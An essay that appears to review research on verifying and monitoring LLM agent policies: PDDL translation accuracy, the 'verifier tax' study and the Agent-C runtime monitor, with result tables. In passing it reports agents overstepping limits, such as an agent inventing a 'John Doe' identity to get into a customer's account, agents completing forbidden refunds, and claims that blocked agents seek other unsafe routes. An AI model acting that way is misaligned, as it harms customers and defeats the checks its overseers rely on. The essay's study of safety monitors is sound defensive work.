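Language models can make mistakes when they translate rules into formal notation. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, and their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark kept the original meaning.

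The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on translating descriptions of planning problems into a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Of the files that GPT-4o wrote without being given examples, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for the best fine-tuned model. To compare meanings, Zuo and colleagues turned each file into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and tested whether the result matched the graph of a correct file.

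This is good evidence that valid syntax says little about meaning, but it is a poor estimate of how often a safety policy would be wrong today:

- GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and much better ones now exist.
- The files are long. In the largest of the three domains, more than half contain 41 to 60 facts, and one wrong fact makes the file wrong. If a model got each of 50 facts right 97% of the time, independently, only 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of its files would be correct. The refund policy is a single line.
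- The models translated only the starting situation and the goal. Dantas and colleagues warn of wrong preconditions and effects, but those are in a separate file that Zuo and colleagues took as given.

Temporal logic is closer to what agent policies need. Dantas and colleagues report that one translation tool, NL2Spec, was right 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.11% of the time when users could help resolve ambiguities.

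Some requirements have no correct translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) therefore uses 90 goals, half of which PDDL can't express. People wrote the goals without seeing the formal models, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL. A good translator should report when the language can't express a goal. Otherwise it may produce a formula like Agentproof's "Deploy approval", which puts the approval after the deployment.

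Dantas and colleagues suggest producing two translations and searching for a case that satisfies only one. For the policy on `refund_large` and the policy on totals, one such case is a run with two payments of 450. Dantas and colleagues would return the difference to the language model, but it seems better to ask the shop, since the model may lack the information to tell what the shop meant. Comparing the translations can't reveal a mistake that both share.

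### The "verifier tax"

Even with the right policy, blocking unsafe actions might not lead to good results. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes, and they list "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate) among the field's main claims.

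The study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, three times each. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt. It could reject a proposed action, but a third rejected proposal in the same turn went through anyway. The table compares agents without a verifier and agents whose verifier had the policy rules:

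| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | With verifier: completed | With verifier: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and slightly higher with one in three of the four rows, so the verifier doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither and 7.7% for episodes with both.

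The evidence that agents look for other unsafe routes after being blocked is also weak. In an example from Sah and colleagues, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted this invented identity, and the agent got into the account. The agent had no verifier to block it, so the example doesn't show what agents do after being blocked.

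The 94% is GPT-OSS-20B's figure for the retail tasks alone, and it is hard to reconcile with an audit that found invented or otherwise unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes. The rule that lets a third rejected proposal through can't explain the discrepancy, because only 28 episodes in the whole study reached that limit. Perhaps the verifier and the audit counted different things.

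Sah and colleagues themselves use "verifier tax" mainly to mean that verification multiplies token use by 2.0 to 2.8. They also sensibly propose having ordinary code reject any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session. The refund plan needs a similar check. Its policy doesn't mention where the `id` came from, so the proof covers every `id` the agent could pass to `get_order`, including one it invented.

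### The case for checking at runtime

With so many assumptions about what will happen later, it may seem better to check each action when its data is available. Dantas and colleagues recommend this for agents that plan as they go. A strong example is Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built as a monitor with a formal policy language. The refund policy would be

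Before(refund_large(order = o₁), True, request_approval(order = o₂), o₁ == o₂).

Policies can also query the shop's current records. One retail rule allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card, so Agent-C looks up how the customer paid. CaMeLoT had to leave out several of CaMeL's policies because they depend on such facts.

For each proposed tool call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the policy. If none could, it discards the call and has the language model generate another. With open-weight models it can back up within a half-written call, which saves tokens, but with closed models it has to prompt again.

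Kamath and colleagues measured how often agents obeyed the policies and how often they completed a task while obeying them, which they call utility. With Agent-C, no agent broke a policy:

| Model and tasks | Obeyed policies without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
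| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The utility reported for Agent-C is the same measure as the safe success rate that Dantas and colleagues describe as unreported. The rate of 80.5% shows that agents can still get work done when unsafe calls are blocked, at least with capable models. On 17 retail tasks in which users wanted something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

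These results and Soteria's ablation, in which the monitor prevented most of the violations, make a good case for monitors. But perfect obedience mostly follows from the design, and it is only as good as the policies. Agent-C also has the problem of changing data. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process modifies the records, and Agent-C reads them before it calls a solver that may take up to two minutes.

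Defenders of verification mainly reply that a monitor works with one run and may stop it halfway. Suppose the version of the refund plan that logs damage before asking for approval must also follow two rules: a large refund requires a "yes" from the manager, and every damage log for a large order must lead to a large refund. For a damaged order of 620, Agent-C would allow `log_damage`, because the manager might say yes. If the manager says no, the agent can neither pay nor undo the log. The agent may keep asking, because the solver still finds a possible continuation in which the manager says yes. If the agent gives up, the run ends in an error state with the refund still owed. Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance covers only runs that end in the safe state.

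A verifier that examined the same plan in advance would follow the branch for each answer and reject the plan before the agent logged anything. The author could then move the logging step to after the approval.

### What each method can decide

Which of the two methods to use depends on the property being checked. Both columns below assume that the policy is correct. The verifier also needs a complete plan and reliable tool contracts.

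| Property | Example | Verifier, in advance | Monitor, at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | approval comes before a large refund | yes, for every run | yes, for the current run |
| Current facts | the refund goes to the card that paid | only that the plan checks this | yes, if the fact can't change before the call |
| Something must happen | every damage log leads to a refund | yes, if the tools return and any loops end | can notice a missing step but can't guarantee it |
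| Something must be possible | some orders can get a large refund | yes, if the model includes the guards accurately | only if a run happens to do it |
| Secrets | the agent's visible calls don't reveal a balance | yes, by comparing branches, with some false alarms | only by also stopping some harmless runs |
| Sound judgement | the item was really damaged | no | no |

Verification before execution can be combined with runtime checks when a plan depends on current facts. For example, a verifier can prove that every path to a payment goes through a tool that checks the card and pays in one atomic step. The tool checks the card once it is known, and the plan already has a branch for a failed check.
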